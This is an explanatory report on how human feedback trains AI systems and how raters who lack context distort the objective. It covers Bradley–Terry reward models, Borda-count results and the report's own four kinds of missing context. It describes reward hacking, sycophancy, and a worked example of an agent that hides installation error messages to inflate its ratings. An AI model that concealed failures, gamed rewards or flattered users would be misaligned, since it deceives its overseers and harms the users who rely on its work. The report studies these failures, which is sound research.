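# Human Feedback as a Way to Specify What Autonomous Systems Should Do, and the Problem of Feedback Given Out of Context

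## How human feedback becomes an objective, and what context it can lack

Human feedback is any human signal about a system's behaviour that somebody uses to change it. It can be a rating, a comparison of two attempts, a correction, a comment, or an action that reveals what the person wanted. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs, image generators and assistants based on large language models, instead of, or in addition to, hand-written objectives. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one model learns to predict human judgements and a second learns to score well on those predictions. Much of the feedback comes from people other than the eventual users. These people often know little about the circumstances in which the system will act, and they usually judge its behaviour before the consequences appear.

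### The specification problem

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores each action, and training adjusts the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action or reply, so that later actions score higher. Games suit this method because they have a score or a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordering food, answering emails and running a business have neither. The objective of such tasks exists only in the user's intentions, and the user's own understanding of it is implicit.

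A home robot is a common example. Suppose its designer, the person who builds the system and writes or tunes its objective, wants it to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function has to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is far from clear how to construct one. Rough approximations are easy to find, such as rewarding the robot for every object that leaves the tabletop, but a robot that swept the plates onto the floor would then get the maximum score. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to measure.

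Rewarding only the finished egg closes that loophole, but a robot that moves at random may never scramble an egg and so never receive a signal to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that these additions often reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. Their examples include agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

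Even a skilled designer can lack the facts needed to specify what a system should do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that arrives in a new home after general training elsewhere. It still has to learn where the family stores its things, which tools belong in which place, and what the family does not want it to do, none of which a designer at the factory can know. Assistants that answer questions have a similar gap, because what counts as helpful depends on who is asking. The underlying language model learned to predict the next token, roughly the next word, of pages from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

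Leike and colleagues proposed that people teach a system what to achieve by judging its behaviour, while the system learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Someone who cannot do a backflip, for example, might still train a robot to do one. They considered only one agent and one user, so the judge was also the user, and they set aside the question of whose preferences to follow. The second assumption also requires that the judge see the outcome. Since then, systems have been trained on feedback from judges who were not the users and from judges who did not see the outcome.

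### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Designers give feedback whenever they watch a system and tune it, and they also shape the feedback others give. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions that their hired judges followed and settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room. One instruction was to reward admitting uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained the model, suspected that this instruction taught it to hedge. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it.

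An operator supervises a running system and can intervene by taking over or correcting it while it is acting. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of teleoperators who monitor the motion plans that a language model generates. A rater is somebody whom a company recruits to judge outputs that serve somebody else, such as a contractor who compares two replies to a stranger's question. The user is the person the system should serve, and may give feedback by pressing a thumbs-down button or rewriting the assistant's draft. One person can fill several of these roles, but as systems grow into products, different people tend to fill them.

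The signals people give also vary. A scalar rating is a single number; InstructGPT's raters, for example, scored the overall quality of replies from 1 to 7. In a comparison, the person only chooses the better of two attempts, and Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, as when a rater writes the reply that the assistant should have given. Demonstrations convey a lot of information, but Kaufmann and colleagues caution that some tasks have no good demonstrator, that a system trained this way has difficulty outperforming its teacher, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

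Corrections change the behaviour directly. PRELUDE, one of the systems that Zou and colleagues survey, infers a writer's hidden preferences from the writer's edits to its drafts. Feedback in words can include reasons. In the data behind *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a human explains each preference between two replies in a sentence or two. Implicit signals are by-products of ordinary behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, or the way somebody moves a control slider.

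Feedback that takes less effort to give tends to be less informative. Zou and colleagues note that ratings and comparisons are easy to collect but give little guidance on what to fix. Corrections give a clear signal but take more effort, while implicit signals can be collected without disturbing anyone but are ambiguous. Comparisons have become the most common form of feedback. Metz and colleagues remark that people often take RLHF to mean "RL from human *preferences*", and they regard pairwise comparison as a very limited way to communicate with a machine.

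### From comparisons to a trained policy

InstructGPT is a useful example of how RLHF works step by step. To get a starting policy, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate replies that raters had written to about 13,000 prompts.

They then collected comparisons. For each prompt, the model produced four to nine replies, and a rater ranked them. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

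Next came the reward model, a reward function that a neural network learns from human judgements. It takes a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, r. To connect that number with what raters choose, RLHF borrows a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Solving the formula for the reward gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. If 73% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only differences affect predictions, so adding five points to every reply would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose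 a zero point, and they used the average score of the replies that raters had written.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the raters' choices probable. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply 1.0 higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scored the chosen reply 1.0 lower. The adjustment to the model is larger in the second case.

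The last step trains the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends there. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left to itself this process would go too far, because the reward model is only an estimate and some replies score well through its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting policy, so that each reply y to a prompt x earned

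r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives to the reply, π_start(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets how much straying costs. If training has made some reply ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the reply has to earn 2.3β in extra reward to pay for the change. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

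Besides using a penalty, researchers can guard against this problem by collecting new feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons had covered clumsy play, so the reward model learned only part of the true objective. They got better results when they kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. Data produced by the version of the system being trained is called on-policy data.

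The Bradley–Terry formula compares two scores, each computed from the prompt and a reply. It has no separate input for who is asking or why, so a user's medical history enters the calculation only if she types it into the prompt. It also leaves out what happens after the reply, because the episode ends there. Developers could add a description of the user or a later report of the result to x, but they usually do not collect that data.

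Missing facts also make the scores hard to interpret. A reward gap of 1.0 could equally result from every rater leaning mildly towards A, or from 73 raters in 100 having a need that A serves and the other 27 having a need that B serves. The second case is an example of hidden context, and the next section sets out the mathematics. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for slips of attention but not for a missing fact that pushes most raters in the same wrong direction.

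### How the method arose

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people trained a program to play Tetris by sending it positive and negative signals while they watched. The program learned to predict the signal each possible move would earn and chose the move with the highest prediction. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the self-taught methods Knox and Stone list for comparison had cleared at most five by that point. Three of those four methods later cleared thousands of lines or more per game, but they needed 1,500 to 5,000 games to peak.

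TAMER's program tried to maximize only the immediate signal. Knox and Stone justified this by assuming that the trainer had already taken each move's long-term implications into account. The assumption is reasonable for Tetris, because the trainer can see the whole board and the rules are predictable. But it made the program rely entirely on the trainer's foresight, and later methods have often relied on human foresight in the same way in settings where the person giving feedback can see far less.

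According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed in 2011 to infer the objective from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues scaled that idea up to deep neural networks in 2017, and their main achievement was reducing the amount of human feedback it needed. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then chose between pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each, taking three to five seconds per choice. Each simulated robot task took 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agents' behavior. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 judgements cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

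On the robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function, but results on the Atari games were more mixed. To show that the method could teach a behavior that had no reward function, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons they judged themselves, in under an hour.

In the same experiments, raters shown short clips needed a while just to understand the situation. Longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context, though they yielded less information per frame. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

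With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to general-purpose assistants. It hired about 40 contractors, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, to judge replies to prompts that came mostly from its customers. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. A separate group who had supplied no training data agreed with them, so the model had learned more than the particular tastes of the contractors who trained it.

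Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters could misread what a user intended, because the raters had not written the prompts. The raters did their best to infer the intention and skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. They also could not see where a prompt or a reply would be used. For a time they marked replies as "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about use. A toxic reply does damage in a chatbot but may help somebody who is building a filter for toxic text.

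Two raters agreed about 73% of the time. This is a different quantity from the 73% in the worked example, since two raters would agree 73% of the time if about 84% of raters favoured the same reply in every pair. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged only once, so the data usually can't be used to identify the prompts on which raters disagreed.

Developers now combine comparisons with other sources of judgement. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria, or written checklists for grading replies, in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but cautions that developers often document such practices only in part. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences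 and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision for answers that cannot be checked automatically. An AI judge can also apply written principles. In the research project *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model reads Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and picks the reply that best fits it. Such a judge can lack the same context as a human rater, because it too works from only the prompt and the reply unless somebody gives it more.

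### Four things that can be missing

Feedback is out of context when the person giving it doesn't know the user's needs, the situation, the outcome, or the rest of the interaction. These four categories are this report's own. Metz and colleagues make a related distinction between personal context (the human's background), task context, and the context of an utterance within a longer exchange, and they observe that current approaches to RLHF often don't account for these. Their division has no separate category for the outcome, which is often what the user cares about most.

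The question "Is coffee good for you?", used in *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), illustrates all four. Suppose an assistant replies with a paragraph on antioxidants and mental alertness, and a rater must decide whether it is better than a more guarded reply.

The first thing a rater may not know is what the user needs. In the original example, a follow-up question establishes that the user has hypertension, and the cheerful paragraph is unacceptable for people with certain health conditions. The five-word coffee question doesn't mention this, so a rater who hasn't seen the follow-up has to imagine a user, and two raters may imagine different ones, such as a biochemist and a worried teenager. Needs also include what the person wants from a reply. Malaviya and colleagues list expertise, age, profession and cultural background among the things a query can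 leave out, along with the desired length, format and level of detail.

The situation consists of facts about the setting in which the system acts, regardless of who the user is. The coffee question might arrive through a hospital's app on the morning of an operation for which the patient must fast, or through a coffee merchant's shopping assistant. A general account of coffee's health effects would leave out the fast, which is what matters most to the patient that morning. InstructGPT's raters lacked this kind of information. People rating a robot can lack it because of the camera angle, which is how raters misjudged the grasping robot discussed in the next section.

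The outcome is what the user did with the reply and how it turned out. She may have gone from one cup a day to five and stopped sleeping, or she may have given up coffee for no good reason and had a week of headaches. A rater decides within minutes, before any of this has happened. Leike and colleagues argued for learning from judgements because outcomes are easier to evaluate than behaviour is to produce. Here the rater evaluates the reply and can only guess at the outcome, and guessing takes some of the medical knowledge that learning from judgements was supposed to make unnecessary.

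A rater who sees only one question and one reply misses the rest of the interaction, meaning whatever came before and after. Three messages earlier, the user may have written that she takes tablets for her blood pressure, or that she already knows about antioxidants and wants to hear about sleep. Her next message may be a complaint that the assistant ignored her. Christiano and colleagues' contractors similarly missed what happened outside the two-second clips they judged.

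The categories overlap. A user's hypertension is a need, but if she mentioned it earlier, it is also part of the conversation, and showing the rater the whole conversation would reveal it. If she never mentioned it, somebody would have to ask her. The categories are still useful because they have different remedies. Somebody can ask the user about her needs, describe the situation in which the system runs, and either wait for the outcome or forecast it.

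Queries like the coffee question are common in the datasets that researchers use to evaluate language models. Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 queries from five such datasets and had a language model classify them, allowing more than one label per query. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective, and 18% lacked information essential to any answer. For 1,881 queries, just over half, three different language models all judged that a good reply needed further context. These figures are rough because models did the sorting. Human annotators checked a sample of the follow-up questions that the models proposed and considered about three quarters important.

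Letting users give the feedback would solve some of this, because the person with hypertension usually knows that she has it. However, when she rates an answer, she does not yet know how following it will turn out. If she loves coffee, she may well reward the assistant for telling her that five cups are fine. Training on many such ratings can push a system towards sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or good for them.

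## What theory says about judgements made without context

Missing context can damage RLHF in two ways. The rater may know something that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's own state of health, or the system may have information that the rater never sees, such as an error message it has suppressed. The mathematical analyses of these two cases both assume unlimited feedback, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the failures they describe.

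### Pooled comparisons amount to a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This makes its answers slightly better for the majority but much worse for the students who need the grant.

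In their formal model, an answer a has a worth u(a, z) that depends on a hidden fact z, such as the rater's income, the instructions the rater was following, or a passing error of judgement. Given z, the rater picks the answer with the higher worth. The training data do not include z. They contain only p(a, b), the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins across all raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election under the Borda rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. With n possible answers, the equivalent for an answer is its average win rate:

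BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

The sum includes a comparison of the answer with itself, which counts as a half.

The result follows from how training sets the scores. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the loss reaches its minimum when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Suppose answer a has more total wins than answer b. If a's score were equal to or lower than b's, the left-hand side would predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts the data. So a must have the higher score. Only the total matters, not how much each rater gained from the winning answer.

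Judgements made without context can favour the answer that is worse on average. Suppose a question has two possible answers. For 60% of users, answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0.8. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If the raters have the same mix of needs as the users and always pick the answer that would serve them better, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But A's average worth is 0.6, while B's is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. If each user got the answer that suited them, the average would be 1.0.

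The reward gap here is only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but reinforcement learning amplifies it. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives A. With a penalty of β = 0.1, a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving A about 98% of the time, so the 40% would almost always get an answer worth nothing to them.

Choosing A over B loses 0.28 because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. If B were worth 0.01 to the majority instead of 0.8, its average worth would fall to 0.406 and A would be the right choice, yet every rater would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can always identify the answer with the higher average worth. The remaining 0.12, between B's 0.88 and the ideal 1.0, is lost by giving everybody the same answer. Recovering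 it requires information about which kind of user is asking, which better measurement of average worth would not provide.

The Borda count and a majority vote agree when there are only two answers, but they can differ when there are three. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with answers X, Y and Z. X is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, Y is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and Z is worth 2 to everyone. X has the highest average worth, at 6, and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But Y beats Z by 90 to 10, which gives Y a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for X. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although it would have scored X higher if nobody had compared either of them with Z. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule, which can fail to select an option that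 beats every other one head to head.

The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% who like X best claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would drop to 0.40 and X would win. A developer who has estimated the win rates could apply a different voting rule, such as Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority. Copeland's rule would select X without any new data. But it would still select A over B in the two-answer example, because it also doesn't account for how much each person gains.

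### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model put out a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits them so that the probability of a beating b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. An answer that suits some people and fails others should end up with a wide spread. A developer can then inspect such answers, or train the policy cautiously by rewarding it for the low end of each answer's range.

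They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which people had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not reveal which one applied and the criterion would be a hidden context. They trained reward models on the mixture and checked them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32% when they compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared the bottom 1% of each range. It picked the more helpful reply to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

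The method also detected the mixture without any information about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the replies and how much from hidden context. In the version that uses a mean and standard deviation, the replies explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

These results are encouraging for a warning system, but they come from scoring pairs of existing replies with a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores. Caution also suited this test because the harmful reply had the wide spread of scores. In the Pell Grant example, the information about the grant divides people, so a cautious system might well leave it out.

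For the two-answer question, the comparisons give only the 60% win rate, which fixes the fraction inside Φ at about 0.25 but doesn't determine the individual means and spreads. The model could learn that A is the riskier answer only from comparisons with many other answers. Even then, the cautious choice would be to give everyone B. Raising the average from 0.88 to 1.0 would require giving the system some description of the user, which is the idea behind context-aware reward models.

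### Raters who see only part of what happened

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The raters approved of clips in which the hand only appeared, from the camera's angle, to be holding the object. Training on such judgements teaches a robot to look as if it is grasping. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as an early example of raters misreading what they observed, and works out when training will produce this kind of behaviour.

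Their model distinguishes states from observations. A state is everything that is true of the environment at a given moment, such as the hand's position in three dimensions. An observation is what the rater gets to see of it, such as a flat image, and different states can produce the same observation. The policy acts on the states. The rater sees only the observations and forms a belief about which sequence of states lies behind them, written B(s′|o) for a sequence s′ and observations o. If G(s) is the true worth of a sequence and O(s) is what the rater sees of it, its apparent worth is the average over everything the rater thinks might have happened:

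G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The rater compares attempts by their apparent worth, with Bradley–Terry noise, so the reward model learns apparent worth, G_obs, instead of true worth, G. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise its average apparent worth, J_obs, rather than its average true worth, J.

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's results by more, on average, than the reference policy's, and the policy appears better. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy's results by less than the reference policy's, but the policy is actually worse because it has given up something of value to make a better impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting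 going through last week's work, so that the adviser is very well informed but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

They then proved that if each state always produces the same observation, and RLHF arrives at a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would have rejected. The reason is simple accounting. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. For every policy,

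J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J. This is possible only if the selected policy has one or both of the two failures, a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also install CUDA with a setting that discards error messages. If that installation failed and the rater knew, they would want to subtract 1 more point. But when the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

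Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean stopping or a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so a silent log appears to be worth −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 2 points better when it is actually 1 point worse. The table averages over successes and failures. Its last two columns show a second case, in which CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

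| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True worth, trusting rater | Apparent worth, trusting rater | True worth, suspicious rater | Apparent worth, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because it appears to be worth 4.5. This result is called deceptive inflation. RLHF would select honest reporting only if the rater were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

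The suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because the next installation will probably fail. But stopping produces a log with no output for that installation, which the rater distrusts. RLHF instead selects a policy that attempts the installation and reports any failure, because this shows that nothing was hidden. This overjustification lowers the agent's score by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy, so telling raters to be more sceptical is not a general solution.

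The rater's belief stays fixed in these calculations. Once training has produced a policy that always hides its errors, every silent log comes from a run in which something failed, and a rater who knew this would give silent logs lower ratings. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would give correct feedback on average, but they regard such a rater as unrealistic. Waiting for the outcome would also help, since a user who tried to run something on the graphics card would quickly discover that CUDA was missing.

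### When knowing what the rater saw is enough

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If the developer knew what the rater saw and what they concluded from it, the training procedure could use this to look for the true rewards that explain the rater's choices. This works only if a single set of rewards fits those choices.

Lang and colleagues give an exact condition. Let the matrix **B** turn the true worth of each sequence of states into the apparent worth of each log, and let **Γ** turn the reward for each state into the total for each sequence. The comparisons determine the true worths, up to a constant, if and only if

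ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

Any change to the rewards that alters the total for some sequence must also alter the apparent worth of at least one log.

The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent chose to discard errors, so we can infer only an average value over the two cases from the rater's comparisons. Suppose the rater considers the cases equally likely. Both have a true value of 11, but values of 1 for installing without discarding errors and 21 for installing while discarding them would explain the rater's choices equally well. A system that settled on 1 and 21 would learn to discard errors even though its model of the rater was perfectly accurate.

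The condition holds in another of the paper's examples, where the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the log shows nothing after the Python installation, the agent may have installed NumPy or stopped. The states involved in stopping also occur in other sequences that the rater can identify with certainty. Comparisons involving those sequences determine the value of stopping, and the value of a silent success can then be found by subtraction.

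Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of training with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of them. The version that modelled the rater's view found it in three, though they attribute one of those to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred worths. Applying the second method to real people would be difficult, since beliefs differ between raters and nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a computer. As alternatives, they suggest paying for some evaluations in which the rater sees everything that happened, and finding a way for raters to question the system about what they could not see.

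### What a rater's judgement is for

The calculations so far assume that feedback should reveal what is worth most to the user, but developers have not always asked raters for that. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play. In the extension model, raters judge as the designers would if they had time. In the evidence model, raters help establish something the designers do not know, which may be a fact or the views of a community. In the authority model, raters have a right to decide, as a randomly selected citizens' panel might, and the designers should follow the decision even if they disagree.

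Each role calls for a different way of collecting feedback:

| Role of the judgement | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this reply true? | Usually go with the majority |
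| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Preserve the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening is consistent with trying to copy the researchers' judgement, but it would undermine an attempt to learn what users need. In the two-answer example, a team who all preferred A could screen out many of the raters who needed B, making a 60% majority look like a consensus.

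Coyne also criticises instructions that leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This instruction does not specify whether they should apply company policy, their own opinion or community standards. Raters who interpret the task differently are answering different questions, but the reward model is trained as if they had all answered the same one, so the developer's own instructions create another form of hidden context.

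He recommends collecting feedback separately for different qualities. Evidence should settle whether a medication dose is correct. Designers can reasonably decide on an assistant's tone, and a representative public should decide how it handles political controversies. This would separate disputes that a single overall rating mixes together, but someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. Raters judging an answer to an unknown user would also still have little guidance about whose needs to consider.

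In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A rater's preference between two replies is useful as evidence about those standards but is not itself the target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses their phrase "goodness-of-a-kind" to make the same point, that raters judge whether an output is good of its kind in a particular context, which is different from reporting what the eventual user prefers.

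This changes the question the rater has to answer. A rater who doesn't know the user cannot say which answer that user would prefer, but she may be able to say how a good assistant should reply to someone whose circumstances it does not know. Asked about coffee, a good assistant would probably mention blood pressure or ask about it. In the two-answer example, a rater who considered the range of possible users would choose B, even if A would suit her better personally. She would then already have weighed the different needs that a simple vote leaves out.

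This works only if she realises that the other 40% exist and has some idea of how badly A would serve them. It doesn't help with hidden error messages, since an agent that conceals a failure can appear to meet the standards of a good assistant. It also depends on who defines the role, since a hospital and a coffee merchant may have different ideas of a good assistant, and so may the merchant and its customers.

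### The case for pooling

The best defence of pooling is that it works well when people want the same thing and differ only in their mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random, independent variation to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their true average value. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of recognising the more accurate of two replies, independently of one another, the majority will choose correctly about 98% of the time. Judgements of many qualities that matter in an assistant, such as correct arithmetic and clear prose, are close to this case. In the two-answer example, by contrast, adding raters would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

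Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's valuation of an answer with its percentile among that person's valuations of all the answers, then averaging across people. Somebody with extreme views therefore cannot outweigh everyone else by caring more. Ignoring preference strength harmed the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Asking people how strongly they feel would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

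A majority vote also has some claim to fairness when people with a real stake take part and have a reasonable chance of winning on other issues. Coyne cites this as a reason for a minority to accept the result. This argument is much stronger for questions that need a common answer, such as a policy on offensive language, than for the two-answer example, because an assistant can give different replies to different people. The 60% lose nothing if the other 40% get B. Pooling is hardest to defend where needs differ, the stakes are unequal, and the system could find out which user it is serving.

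### What the proofs assume about people and training

The Borda result holds even if raters are biased, inconsistent or careless, because the analysis treats all of these as hidden context. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume a fixed set of answers, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, raters compare replies that the current policy happens to produce, usually once each, and a neural network generalises from these comparisons to replies that nobody has judged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites related objections by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a short list of separate candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and that the model changes while developers are collecting data. The proof therefore describes well what the training objective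 favours, but a real reward model may not rank its answers in exact Borda order.

Lang and colleagues assume much more about the person. Their rater has fixed values, averages over every possible explanation of the log, and chooses between attempts with Bradley–Terry noise. They acknowledge that real people don't do this, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their theorem does not establish that, though it is plausible for a tired rater with thousands of lines to read. Another rater might instead become suspicious after several silent logs, open a terminal and check whether CUDA was installed.

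They also assume that training finds the policy with the highest apparent worth. Actual training stops earlier, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, so training may never find a trick that would score higher. The software examples have about seven states and a few possible strategies, with rewards that Lang and colleagues chose to make the failures easy to see. They show that a rater's limited view can be enough for concealment to raise a system's score. How often this happens in deployed systems, and how much it harms users, depends on what raters can see, what they believe and how far training goes. These have to be measured.

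## Studies of designers who write objectives away from the users

Designers usually tune a reward function in a simulator, before the system has any users, so they can lack the same context that hired raters lack. Self-driving cars are a good case for studying the consequences, because researchers publish their reward functions and anyone can check them with arithmetic.

### An audit of rewards for driving

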